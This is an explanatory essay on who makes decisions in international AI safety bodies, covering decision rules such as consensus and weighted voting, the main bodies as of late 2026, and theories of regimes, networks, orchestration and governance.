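# Who decides in international AI safety institutions: states or networks?

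## Which international bodies deal with AI safety, and what do they decide?

International AI safety institutions are the organisations, forums and informal groups through which governments, public testing bodies and companies in different countries deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most are only a few years old. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up an AI treaty. Nine countries and the EU run a joint network on testing AI models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for working across borders, which is that people can use or misuse an AI product far from where a company built it, so a country's rules may fail to protect even its own population.

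By that time international organisations were already producing more AI rules and guidelines than national authorities. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a Council of Europe inventory with 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. (A count like this gives a list of principles the same weight as a statute, so it measures activity rather than effect.)

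It is harder to say who makes these decisions, because some acts that can shape AI safety across borders don't look like decisions by states. When ministers vote to let another country join a treaty on AI, states are clearly deciding. But testing institutes in ten places might agree on one way of scoring a model's answers, and that method may affect which models look dangerous in all ten, although no minister has voted and nobody has signed a treaty. The same is true when a company lets a government laboratory examine an unreleased model. If the company refuses, the laboratory has nothing to examine.

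### Models, developers and testers

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. An unchanged model stops being a frontier model when much better ones appear. A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which the developer normally keeps on computers it controls before release.

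An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Singapore and Canada still use that name, but several other governments do not. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. It dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 but is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The institutes' joint group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025).

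*Pre-deployment testing* means that an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Testers might check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, or whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. The timing matters because the developer can still add safeguards or postpone the release before anyone else has the model. It also means that outside testers can get access only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

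Results also depend on how the testers work. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at each problem and another gives it ten, they will probably report different abilities for the same model. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's first guidance document covers the choice of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the settings under which the model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous will rely on somebody's decisions about these questions.

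### Seven ways to reach a decision

International bodies use a fairly small number of decision rules, and an invented case shows how much depends on which rule a body uses. Ten governments belong to an AI safety body, and twenty developers work in their territories. Under a proposal before the body, every member would require its developers to submit each frontier model to two weeks of outside testing before release. Nine governments support the proposal, but the tenth, home to eight of the twenty developers, opposes it.

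Under *unanimity* every member must agree, so one refusal defeats a proposal. The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses this rule for amendments, which come into force only after all parties have accepted them (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 28).

A decision passes by *consensus* if no member formally objects, and no vote takes place. In a body of ten governments, one objection blocks a proposal, as it does under unanimity. But under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal may let it pass by keeping quiet, because it wants the other nine to help it on another matter or does not want to stand alone. More often, probably, the members bargain beforehand and agree on a weaker text than nine of them wanted, changing "two weeks" to "adequate time" or "should make" to "should encourage" so that the tenth can accept it.

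With a *simple majority*, a proposal needs more than half of the votes, so the proposal passes by nine to one. The European Parliament approved the Council of Europe treaty by majority vote: 455 members voted for it, 101 voted against, and 74 abstained, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether abstentions count towards the total can matter in a close vote, but it could not have changed this outcome, since 455 is more than half of all 630. The voters were individual politicians, not governments.

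A *qualified majority* is any threshold higher than a simple majority, often two-thirds. With a two-thirds threshold, seven of the ten governments would have to agree, and nine do, so the proposal still passes. If three of those nine changed sides, the vote would be six to four, which is a simple majority but one vote short of two-thirds.

*Weighted voting* gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on its financial share. Suppose each of the ten governments instead gets one vote per developer in its territory. The objector has eight votes and the other nine governments have twelve in total. Twelve votes are enough for a simple majority, but a two-thirds majority takes fourteen, so under that rule the objector can block the proposal alone. The argument for weighting is that a testing rule means little without the countries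 where the developers are, and the argument against it is that people in the other nine countries bear the risks too.

Members can also leave a matter to the judgement of *a chair or secretariat*. A chair with that authority could adopt the testing rule over the one objection, or drop it despite the nine supporters. Governments seldom hand over decisions that important, but they do hand over smaller ones, such as who drafts the text, what goes on the agenda and when the members meet, and these can add up. Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe convention, the organisation's Secretary General convenes the conference of the parties "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties asks.

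Finally, in *parallel voluntary adoption*, members make no joint decision, and each chooses whether to adopt the rule. If nine governments write two weeks of testing into their own law and the tenth does not, the arrangement allows this, but the test reaches only twelve of the twenty developers. It might reach more in time if the nine also apply it to foreign models sold in their markets, since a developer in the tenth country would then have to choose between taking the test and losing its customers in those markets.

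Institutions mix unanimity and majority voting, sometimes within a single sentence of a treaty. Once the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force, Article 31 will govern invitations to non-member states that did not help draft it. All existing parties must first consent. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, must then approve the invitation by a qualified majority, and the committee representatives whose states are parties must vote for it unanimously. A single party can therefore block an invitation that a large majority of ministers supports.

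### Binding and non-binding decisions

How a body decides does not determine whether its decisions are binding. A binding decision creates a legal duty, whereas a government can ignore a recommendation, declaration or other non-binding decision without breaking the law. Ten governments can agree unanimously on a recommendation, while nine can impose a duty on the tenth by majority vote if it has accepted a founding treaty that makes majority decisions binding on everyone. Tallberg and colleagues treat the difference between binding and non-binding decisions as a scale from "hard law", such as treaties and domestic statutes, to "soft law", such as guidelines, standards, declarations and codes of conduct.

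The Council of Europe convention is a binding instrument, but it is not yet in force. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026. The European Union had ratified the convention in May 2026, but it is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them by member states.

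Even once it is in force, the convention will leave governments a lot of room. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will use its own AI Act, Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to companies, and Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". Research on systems not yet available for use falls mostly outside the treaty. Parties must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate", and the treaty does not require the tester to be independent of the developer. A government could therefore comply in full without ever asking a developer to show an unreleased model to anyone.

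Non-binding texts can still influence governments and developers. No institute has to follow the Network's guidance, but if most do, developers will face much the same test wherever they go, and a government that disliked the method would find it awkward to work alone. NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus among Network members reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate US interests there. The first claim calls for some caution because it is an agency's account of its own success. The second indicates that the US thinks the guidance is worth influencing.

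### The main bodies in late 2026

The table covers the bodies mentioned most often in discussions of international AI safety. The EU AI Office is less clearly international than the others because it is part of one regional organisation's executive, but its rules also apply to developers from other continents. The Frontier Model Forum has no government members.

| Body | Members | Legal basis | Type of output |
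|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, UK, US | Cooperation without a treaty | Non-binding guidance on testing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers | UN General Assembly resolution | Scientific assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states; companies, academics and civil society take part | UN General Assembly resolution | Discussion and exchange of practice |
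| AI summits | Governments, companies and others at the host's invitation | None beyond the invitation | Declarations and voluntary pledges |
| OECD work on AI | OECD member states; others may sign up to its AI principles | OECD treaty | Non-binding principles, reports |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven governments and the EU | Political agreement | Voluntary code of conduct for developers |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Treaty, not yet in force | Binding duties for parties, once in force |
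| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | EU law, chiefly the AI Act | Binding supervision of general-purpose models in the EU |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Political agreement between leaders | Alert channel for incidents, exchange of testing practice |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers | Private non-profit association | Shared research and recommended practice |

Some entries in the table depend on whose description one accepts. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and helped to lead a session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, wrote that the panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue more modestly, as a platform where governments and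 others discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The table uses the United Nations' description because giving policymakers direction is so far only a hope. The entry for the US-China dialogue rests on remarks by one side. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

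China does not belong to the Network, but its government can discuss testing with the American government in the US-China dialogue and the UN forums. AI safety has no central body comparable to the World Trade Organization in trade. Tallberg and colleagues called the arrangements strongly decentralised in 2023, and this is still true. The main change since then is that there are more forums for assessing evidence and comparing methods. Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that international bodies had begun to set norms but did little to help anyone apply them, and even less to check compliance. Of the bodies in the table, only the AI Office has legal power over developers, and only for models on the EU market.

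## What do theories of international cooperation say about who decides?

In *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, Nye and Keohane (1971) described the view that dominated their field, which they thought was out of date. In that view, states are the only actors that matter, and each state acts as a single unit. Companies, scientists and campaigners affect world politics only by influencing a government's foreign policy. Most later theories keep only part of this view, and they differ over which part.

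Decision-making is *state-centred* when governments make the decisions themselves or hold all the deciding seats in the body that makes them. It is *networked* when several public and private actors negotiate the decisions and none has authority over the others.

### Why states follow rules that nobody enforces

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a *regime* as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Other scholars commonly start from this definition. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual practices for making and carrying out collective choices. In AI testing, a principle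 might be that outside testing prevents accidents, and a norm might be that governments owe each other a warning about dangerous models. A rule could set a three-day deadline for the warning, and a procedure could require consensus to change the deadline.

A regime can exist without a treaty or an organisation, since Krasner's definition covers implicit rules as well as explicit ones. But he excluded arrangements that shift with every change in power or interest. In an example he took from the political scientist Robert Jervis, the combatants in the Korean War refrained from bombing certain sanctuaries, but this was not a regime because they did so only as long as restraint suited them.

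It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a regime has changed. In the 1970s, trade rules began to give developing countries special treatment. Rich countries' governments called this a temporary departure from a regime of equal treatment, while spokespeople for the developing countries saw the same rules as a new regime whose purpose was redistribution.

Why would a self-interested government follow such rules? Suppose two governments each decide whether to require outside testing before developers release a model. If both require it, each gets a benefit of 3. If neither does, each gets 1, because the models are riskier. If only one does, its developers lose customers to the other country, so it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other government does, each does better by not requiring tests (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore end up with 1 when they could have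 had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma, and it is the standard case in which, on Krasner's account, a regime can make a difference.

Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, explained why states create international regimes. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's example of a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry would have to spend $20,000 on indoor drying, whereas the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off without government help. Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. Keohane argued that because world politics offers none of these, states miss deals that would benefit all of them, and they create regimes to supply some of what is missing.

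A regime helps partly by lowering *transaction costs*, the time, effort and money needed to reach and keep agreements. Governments that already have a meeting place, a secretariat and some agreed principles do not have to start again with each new problem. They can also trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Breaking the rules also has more serious consequences. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, a discriminatory trade deal violated the rules and justified retaliation, with consequences for many other issues. The same applies in the testing example if the two governments face the same choice every year. A government that cheats gains 1 in the first year, but loses 2 in every later year if its partner stops cooperating for good.

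Keohane thought that information mattered even more. A government that cannot tell whether its partner will keep a promise may refuse to sign an agreement, just as a buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse to buy. Regimes set standards that governments can use to judge one another's conduct, and their secretariats can supply information that all members trust. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for a government to reach agreements. American officials complained about how much their government leaked, but Keohane argued that foreign partners could at least see how serious it was about an agreement.

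He also noted a self-selection problem. When states share research, the most eager members may be those with much to gain and little to contribute, and the effort fails without the strong members. A testing body made up of countries with no AI developers would have this problem.

A regime changes what a government finds worth doing, but the government still decides. Keohane wrote that governments value their autonomy so highly that institutions with authority over them are usually impossible to establish. If a member breaks the rules, the other members have to punish it themselves. Keohane's example of compliance is the United States, which followed international monetary rules for years although they restricted its freedom of action. It then broke them unilaterally on 15 August 1971. The rules had influenced even the strongest member, but nothing could stop it from leaving once it wanted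 to.

Susan Strange, writing in the same collection as Krasner, was harsher. She thought talk of regimes hid the real causes of behaviour, which were power and interest. She wrote that such arrangements "are only too easily upset" when bargaining power or national interests shift. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of power politics at the time, also left regimes little influence of their own. If Strange and Waltz were right, rules should change soon after power does.

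Keohane answered that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that the main trade and monetary organisations had outlived the American dominance that produced them. The collection's closing essay, *Regimes and the limits of realism*, allowed that regimes could change with a lag after power shifted, and that they could affect power itself. This is plausible, but a lag of unknown length makes the theory hard to refute. A fair test would need a case in which power clearly shifted and enough time then passed for the regime to change.

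### Why security is harder

Regimes help less when each government cares only about being ahead. In the testing example, suppose each government counts only the difference between its own benefit and the other's. The difference is 0 if both test or if neither does, but a government that tests alone is 4 behind. Joint testing is then no better for either side than joint neglect, and each still fears falling behind. Krasner concluded that regimes cannot be relevant in such zero-sum situations, and he cited Jervis on how few security regimes there were.

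Jervis nevertheless thought security regimes were possible under certain conditions, which Krahmann (2003) summarises in *Conceptualizing Security Governance*. States must value peace and cooperation, refrain from expansion, and regard pursuing peace on their own as too burdensome. Such regimes also typically have the backing of the powerful states that helped create them. A regime can outlast the circumstances in which it was created because members resist changes to the status quo, members expect others to return their restraint, and organisations acquire staff and routines. The usual example is the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, when each great power held back because it expected the others to do the same.

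These conditions are hard to meet, and all concern the attitudes of governments, especially powerful ones. Without them, even good committee work will not produce a regime. One would expect a security regime for AI to appear when the leading governments come to see an unrestricted race as worse for themselves than mutual restraint, and to weaken if one of them starts to believe it can win the race.

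In all three versions, states decide. Krasner's regimes coordinate the behaviour of states, Keohane's make it easier for states to agree, and Jervis's depend on what the great powers want. Krahmann (2005), in *Security Governance and Networks*, objected that regime theory excludes other providers of security from the start. She cited an estimate that the ratio of private military contractors to soldiers rose from one in fifty in the 1991 Gulf War to one in ten in the Iraq war that began in 2003. A theory that covers only states will not explain what such companies do or how governments coordinate with them. She proposed the term "security governance", which covers public and private actors who coordinate without a central authority. But she did not claim that states were becoming irrelevant. Governments employ the contractors and fund many of the charities, and she traced some of the growth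 in private activity to deliberate government policy.

### When agencies deal with each other directly

A more radical approach is to stop treating a state as one actor. *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) defined transgovernmental relations as direct interactions among parts of different governments that cabinets or chief executives do not control or closely guide. Such interactions are more likely when officials know their foreign counterparts and when departments of the same government want different things. For example, an environment ministry may have more in common with a foreign environment ministry than with its own government's trade ministry. A *transgovernmental network* is regular cooperation of this kind between specialised agencies, usually without a treaty.

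The article's notes cite a 1969 report on the United Nations' development work, which found "example after example" of ministers who contradicted their own governments. An agriculture minister, for instance, might support a policy in the Food and Agriculture Organization that conflicted directly with what his government wanted for the UN system as a whole, so that in practice his department decided the state's vote.

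Divisions inside a large government can also help a smaller one. In negotiations over American bases in Spain, the United States was divided while Spain had a fairly unified policy, and this partly made up for the difference in power.

International organisations also play a part in these networks. They can influence how officials define a problem and bring together agencies with similar interests that might otherwise never have met. Officials who want to change policy in several countries can also start by working through these organisations. This role is more modest than governing over national governments, but it may be more realistic.

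Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, turned the idea into a general account of world order. In *The Real New World Order*, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state is "unbundling" rather than disappearing, as its courts, regulatory agencies, executives and legislatures each work separately with their counterparts abroad. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) described police investigators, financial regulators and even judges who exchange information and coordinate their work across borders. She thought these networks already promoted convergence between national rules, compliance with international agreements and better cooperation, and that governments should use them more.

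If she were right, we would see officials with technical knowledge choosing the subjects and drafting the texts. National practices would become more alike without a treaty requiring it. Cooperation would continue through at least some quarrels between presidents, because the officials would still have the same problems to solve.

Such a network may not be networked in the sense defined above, though. If every member is a government agency, only governments hold the deciding seats, and the membership list looks entirely state-centred. Whether the network is state-centred in practice depends on how far each agency acts on its own judgement. An official who follows detailed instructions from the cabinet is acting for the state, while one who commits the agency to something the cabinet has never considered, or would dislike, is an independent participant. Telling them apart requires information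 about instructions, vetoes and reversals, which agencies rarely publish.

Networks and treaties can support each other. Keohane observed that regimes encourage contact among working-level officials, who show each other supposedly confidential documents and form coalitions across borders. Kal Raustiala (2002), in *The Architecture of International Cooperation*, described how networks can in turn help treaties. They can make a treaty easier to reach by bringing national practices closer together, help weaker agencies carry out a treaty their governments have signed, and fill gaps where a treaty is vague. A government may, for example, sign a promise to test AI systems "where appropriate" and leave its officials to work out with their foreign colleagues when testing is appropriate, so that a network decides much of the content of an obligation that states have agreed to.

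Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009) replied sceptically in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. Regulators answer to legislatures, ministers and interest groups at home, so they cannot easily accept a rule that hurts their own country's firms. Networks work well when everyone gains from a common practice and has little reason to depart from it. They work badly when members disagree about who should bear the costs, or when a member can profit by cheating, because a network cannot compensate losers or punish cheats. Ten testing institutes could probably agree on how to record a model's answers, but they would find it much harder to agree that one country's most valuable developer should postpone a release. Smooth cooperation on record-keeping would therefore be weak evidence that they could agree on a postponement, which limits how much we can infer from the successful networks Slaughter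 describes.

Another difficulty, particularly in security, is that states often choose informal networks on purpose, as Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) argued in *Varieties of Cooperation*. A network is quick to set up, its founders can leave out governments they do not trust, and members can adapt it or leave without having to withdraw from a treaty. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which participating states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty or secretariat, but states still control it. An informal structure is therefore poor evidence that agencies have gained independence. Better evidence is who created the network, who chose its members and who could shut it down.

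### When several institutions cover the same ground

Krasner wrote about one regime for each area of international relations, such as trade or money, but many areas have several overlapping institutions. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and David Victor (2004) studied the rules on who owns the genetic material in seeds and plants. Agricultural, environmental and trade institutions all had a claim to the subject, and their rules were inconsistent. The members of one institution had treated seeds as a common heritage, while other institutions had promoted national ownership or patents. Raustiala and Victor used the term *regime complex* for several partly overlapping institutions that govern the same area with no hierarchy among them.

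Without a hierarchy among the institutions, nobody has the final authority to settle conflicts between them. Governments can take a proposal to whichever forum is most likely to favour it, a practice called forum shopping. They may even create an inconsistency deliberately, by adopting a rule in one body to put pressure on the rule in another. A veto also loses some of its force, because if one government blocks a text in a consensus body, the others can still adopt it elsewhere, although the new text may cover fewer countries.

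Tallberg and colleagues judged in 2023 that AI governance already fitted this description. They also described three ways to make new rules on AI. Governments can reinterpret existing rules to cover AI, for example by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. They can add provisions to an older treaty, as they did in 2015 when they amended the 1968 road traffic convention to cover automated vehicles. Or they can write a new text. The method probably affects who decides. Reinterpretation suits the lawyers and institutions already in charge of a subject, whereas the sponsors of a new text have more freedom to choose the members and the voting rule.

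Daniel Drezner (2007), in *All Politics Is Global*, saw evidence of state power in regime complexes, even though they resemble a networked world with many centres and no one in command. He counted the United States and the European Union as the great powers of economic regulation because of the size of their markets. When they agree, he argued, their standard will generally prevail, and they can pick a forum that suits it, moving to a smaller club if a universal body resists. When they disagree, each promotes its own standard and international organisations can do little about it. More forums then mean more choices for states that can afford to send experts to all of them and whose absence would make a forum irrelevant. A small state can also choose between forums, but few others will follow it.

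Drezner's account and the idea of a regime complex are compatible as descriptions of the structure, so a long list of overlapping institutions does not favour either one. They differ on who benefits. If forum shopping helps weaker governments and private groups, there should be texts that great powers opposed and later had to accept. If Drezner is right, discussion of a subject should leave a forum soon after a great power loses an argument there, and rules adopted without the great powers should have little effect on anyone's behaviour.

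### How a weak body can work through others

Some international bodies have neither legal power over companies nor enough money to influence them. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (Abbott et al., 2015) describes how such a body can still have influence through *orchestration*. The body enlists intermediaries who share its aims and supports them with money, advice, publicity or an endorsement, and they influence the people whose conduct it wants to change. The intermediaries take part voluntarily, so the body cannot give them orders.

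Suppose a small UN office wants developers to report serious incidents but cannot require them to. It can invite an association of engineers to draft a reporting form, publish a list of companies that use the form, and encourage insurers to ask for it. Insurers have some leverage because companies want cover. If enough insurers ask for the form, the office will have changed the behaviour of developers it has no right to inspect, without a resolution or a vote by any government.

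Orchestration fits the definition of networked decision-making better than a meeting of regulators does, because the participants include private bodies and none of them commands the others. It also shows why formal power and influence can differ. To detect orchestration, one would look for a secretariat that proposed the idea before any government did, and for intermediaries that changed their plans because of its support. If the intermediaries would have acted the same way without that support, the secretariat has only added its name to their work.

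States can stop this by setting the body's mandate and budget, appointing its head or telling it to leave a subject alone. Abbott and colleagues expected orchestration where member states disagree or do not watch closely, since a united membership could act directly or forbid orchestration. A secretariat may therefore have real freedom, but only until a powerful member takes an interest. The intermediaries can also leave, and the office cannot make the insurers stay if they find that the form loses them business.

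### Voluntary cooperation under threat of law

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea of the *shadow of hierarchy* in the 1990s, mainly from domestic and European politics. Private actors or lower-level officials may coordinate voluntarily because a state could impose rules if they failed. Someone observing their talks would see only a negotiation among equals, even though the state influences the result from outside.

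Suppose a legal testing requirement would cost a developer $10 million a year, and a voluntary programme would cost $4 million. If joining the programme were certain to prevent the law, the developer would expect to save money by joining only if it thought the law was more than 40 per cent likely. A government could thus get a working voluntary programme without legislating, provided that its threat to legislate was credible. It would get less cooperation if an election or a change of policy made the law unlikely.

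International bodies have no world government behind them, so the threat of imposed rules usually comes from the domestic law of particular states. A country with a large market can extend that threat to foreign companies that sell there. Ministers may pose a similar threat to their own agencies, because they can take back control of an issue if officials fail to agree or agree on something embarrassing.

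If the threat of state intervention can make companies cooperate, the absence of commands does not show that networks decide. But this theory is hard to test, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, so both intervention and the lack of it seem to confirm the theory. Companies also have other reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding an accident, reassuring customers or getting free advice from government experts. And a state may be unable to write a sensible rule without the companies' knowledge, which gives them some power over the threat itself. The useful evidence is a change in the threat while other things stay much the same. If voluntary cooperation collapses after a government abandons a planned law, the threat was probably the main reason for it. If cooperation continues for years, the participants had reasons of their own.

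### Where the theories disagree

The theories make the same predictions in many ordinary cases. When the important governments and their agencies all want the same thing, a successful meeting does not show who decided. Conflicts are more informative, especially when a great power objects or when leaders quarrel but their officials still have reasons to cooperate.

Agencies that keep exchanging data during a dispute may be acting independently, or political leaders may consider the data too unimportant to cut off. Continued cooperation is stronger evidence of independence if it harms the leaders' interests and they tolerate it, or if they try to end it and fail. When an agency withdraws, we need to know whether it was told to or had lost interest.

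The table states each theory's expectations simply. The power-based account combines the arguments of Strange, Waltz and Drezner, who differ on other points. Verdier has a separate row because he accepts that networks work for some problems but expects them to fail for others.

| Theory | Who sets the agenda? | Who can block? | What happens when a great power objects? | Do agencies keep cooperating when leaders quarrel? |
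|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime theory | Member governments, with help from a secretariat | Any government that the rules allow to object | Existing rules may hold for a time, if leaving would cost it more than complying | Yes, while both governments still value the regime |
| Power-based account | The strongest governments | Great powers; weak states seldom | The rules change, or the subject moves to another forum | Only on matters the leaders consider unimportant |
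| Transgovernmental networks | Specialised officials | An agency whose data or skills the others need | Officials continue with technical work and may soften the objection at home | Yes, often |
| Verdier on the limits of networks | Officials, on technical subjects | Any agency whose country would bear the costs | The network drops the subject or settles for a vague text | Yes on shared methods, no on costly commitments |
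| Regime complex | Different actors in different forums | Members of one forum, but nobody across all of them | The others go ahead elsewhere, perhaps with conflicting rules | In some forums and not in others |
| Orchestration | A secretariat with ideas and contacts | Intermediaries that withdraw, or states that cut the mandate or budget | Work continues through private bodies until states stop it | Private and expert intermediaries carry on |
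| Shadow of hierarchy | The participants, on subjects where a state might legislate | A state able to impose its own rules | Cooperation weakens if the objector was the source of the threat | Yes, while the threat of domestic rules remains credible |

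## How does governance differ from government, and how can a body be placed between them?

Many real bodies show signs of more than one of these theories. A testing group might admit only government agencies and still depend on companies for every model it tests. Krahmann offered a way to describe such mixtures by treating *government* and *governance* as two ideal types, pure cases that help describe real ones even if no real one matches them. Under government, a central state has political control, whereas governance has no central authority. "Government" here means a way of making policy, not a cabinet or its ministers.

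### What the older models missed

Krahmann wanted to explain what happened to security in Europe and North America after the Cold War. NATO took on new members and new tasks. Balance-of-power theorists, who think states mainly act to offset each other's strength, had expected NATO to dissolve without a Soviet threat and European states to become military rivals again. Regime theory did better because it could explain NATO's survival. The idea of a *security community*, a region whose people confidently expect any change to be peaceful, also did better.

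But neither of these explained why security policy was splitting up inside a region at peace. Small groups of countries were founding institutions, such as the Visegrad Group in Central Europe, for their own needs. Many arrangements, like the joint Baltic peacekeeping battalion, were loose and served a single task. NATO and the EU increasingly left missions to changing coalitions of their members, and governments relied more on private companies and charities. Krahmann did not think that any of this threatened the existing alliance.

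She traced the change to tight public budgets, globalisation and a growing awareness of threats that no state could handle alone. Ideas of what counted as a security problem had also widened. She cites figures for 1999 in which wars between states killed about 32,000 people, civil conflicts up to 39,000, and AIDS at least 2.8 million. Armies have little expertise in infectious disease, so governments turned to organisations that had more.

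### A narrow definition

Some scholars use "governance" for any kind of coordination, including control by a state. Krahmann objected that the word then means much the same as "politics". She defined governance as the structures and processes through which public and private actors coordinate their interdependent needs and interests by making and carrying out binding policy decisions without a central political authority. A ministry giving orders to companies is therefore not governance, and neither is a conference where companies and officials only exchange views.

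She also thought that the spread of authority among public and private actors, dating from the 1980s and 1990s, was recent enough to need its own word. But she did not claim it was unprecedented. Some scholars had called it "new medievalism", because political authority was also dispersed in the Middle Ages, and she noted that centralised public services had been mainly a European practice.

### Seven dimensions

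Krahmann took seven dimensions from the literature on governance. Each is a scale that runs from centralised to fragmented.

The national state is the main unit of policy at the government pole of *geographical scope*. Towards the governance pole, authority moves down to local bodies, up to regional or global ones, or sideways to private actors. Governments normally share authority with their international organisations, so moving it up does not create a larger state. Until the early 1990s, the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact centralised security policy in Eastern Europe. A patchwork of smaller groups and separate agreements with NATO then took their place.

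*Functional scope* is how many policy areas one authority coordinates. Under government, a single authority coordinates several, while under governance separate bodies each handle their own area. Krahmann (2005), in *From State to Non-State Actors*, gives the example of the former Yugoslavia, where the United Nations or NATO provided military security, charities handled humanitarian aid and private companies supplied logistics.

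The *distribution of resources* is centralised if the government holds or channels most of the resources a policy needs, and fragmented if public and private actors must pool theirs. *The Privatization of Security Governance* (Krahmann, 2003) cites US government auditors on the American peacekeeping operation in the Balkans. The United States had cut its force from 20,000 troops to 4,400, and one-sixth of the operation's budget went to a single company, Brown and Root, which built camps and supplied food and energy.

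On *interests*, government is based on the idea that individual preferences should give way to a common interest, while governance is based on accepting that interests differ and letting each actor pursue its own as freely as possible. In one of Krahmann's examples, private arms manufacturers design for the largest market, so the French Air Force had to compromise on the specifications of its own fighter jet to suit customers in the Middle East.

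The *norms* behind government are sovereignty, command and control, and redistribution, while those behind governance are limited sovereignty, self-government and the market. For Krahmann, the weakening of sovereignty culminated in NATO's intervention in Kosovo, which the UN Security Council had not authorised.

*Decision-making* at the government pole is hierarchical, with national governments at the top. They decide by majority vote at home and by consensus, as formal equals, in international organisations. At the governance pole, public and private actors at different levels negotiate, and they accept inequality among themselves, for instance through weighted voting. Krahmann's example is the "consensus minus one" rule, which the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (now the OSCE) adopted in 1992. It lets the other members act against a state involved in a conflict even if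 that state objects.

*Policy implementation* under government is centralized, authoritative and, if necessary, coercive. Under governance, participants carry out decisions themselves and comply voluntarily. In Kosovo, for example, each national contingent of the peacekeeping force kept to its own standards, so refugees might live in air-conditioned tents from the United Arab Emirates or in modest shelters from the Turkish contingent.

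Not every dimension applies to every case. Krahmann mentions the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers a subject but no particular region. An arrangement can also become more centralised on one dimension while fragmenting on another.

### From dimensions to questions

The table adapts Krahmann's scheme by turning each dimension into a question with three possible answers. Krahmann did not measure how far any arrangement had moved along these scales, and someone else could reasonably set the boundaries between the answers differently.

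| Dimension | Question | State-centred | Mixed | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Who has authority over the subject, and at what level? | National governments | National governments and intergovernmental bodies together | Bodies at several levels, including private ones |
| Functional scope | Does one authority coordinate the connected subjects? | Yes, all or most of them | Some of them | No, separate bodies each handle their own |
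| Resources | Who holds the money, staff, equipment and information that the work needs? | Governments | Governments, except for something essential that others hold | Public and private actors, none of which could do the work alone |
| Interests | What happens when a participant's interest differs from the common one? | The common interest prevails | It prevails on a few core matters | Each participant follows its own interest |
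| Norms | How do participants justify who does what? | By sovereignty, command or redistribution | By a combination of both kinds of norm | By self-government or the market |
| Decision-making | Who takes part in the decision, and on what terms? | Governments, as formal equals | Governments on unequal terms, or their agencies acting largely on their own judgement | Public and private actors, none of which can give orders to the rest |
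| Implementation | Who carries out the decision, and can anyone compel them? | Governments, under an authority that can compel | Governments and others, with some duties compulsory | Each participant for itself, without compulsion |

The answers should describe what a body does in practice at a given date, because practice can differ from the founding document and both can change. If there is no evidence on a question, it should stay unanswered rather than be marked "mixed", because "mixed" is a finding.

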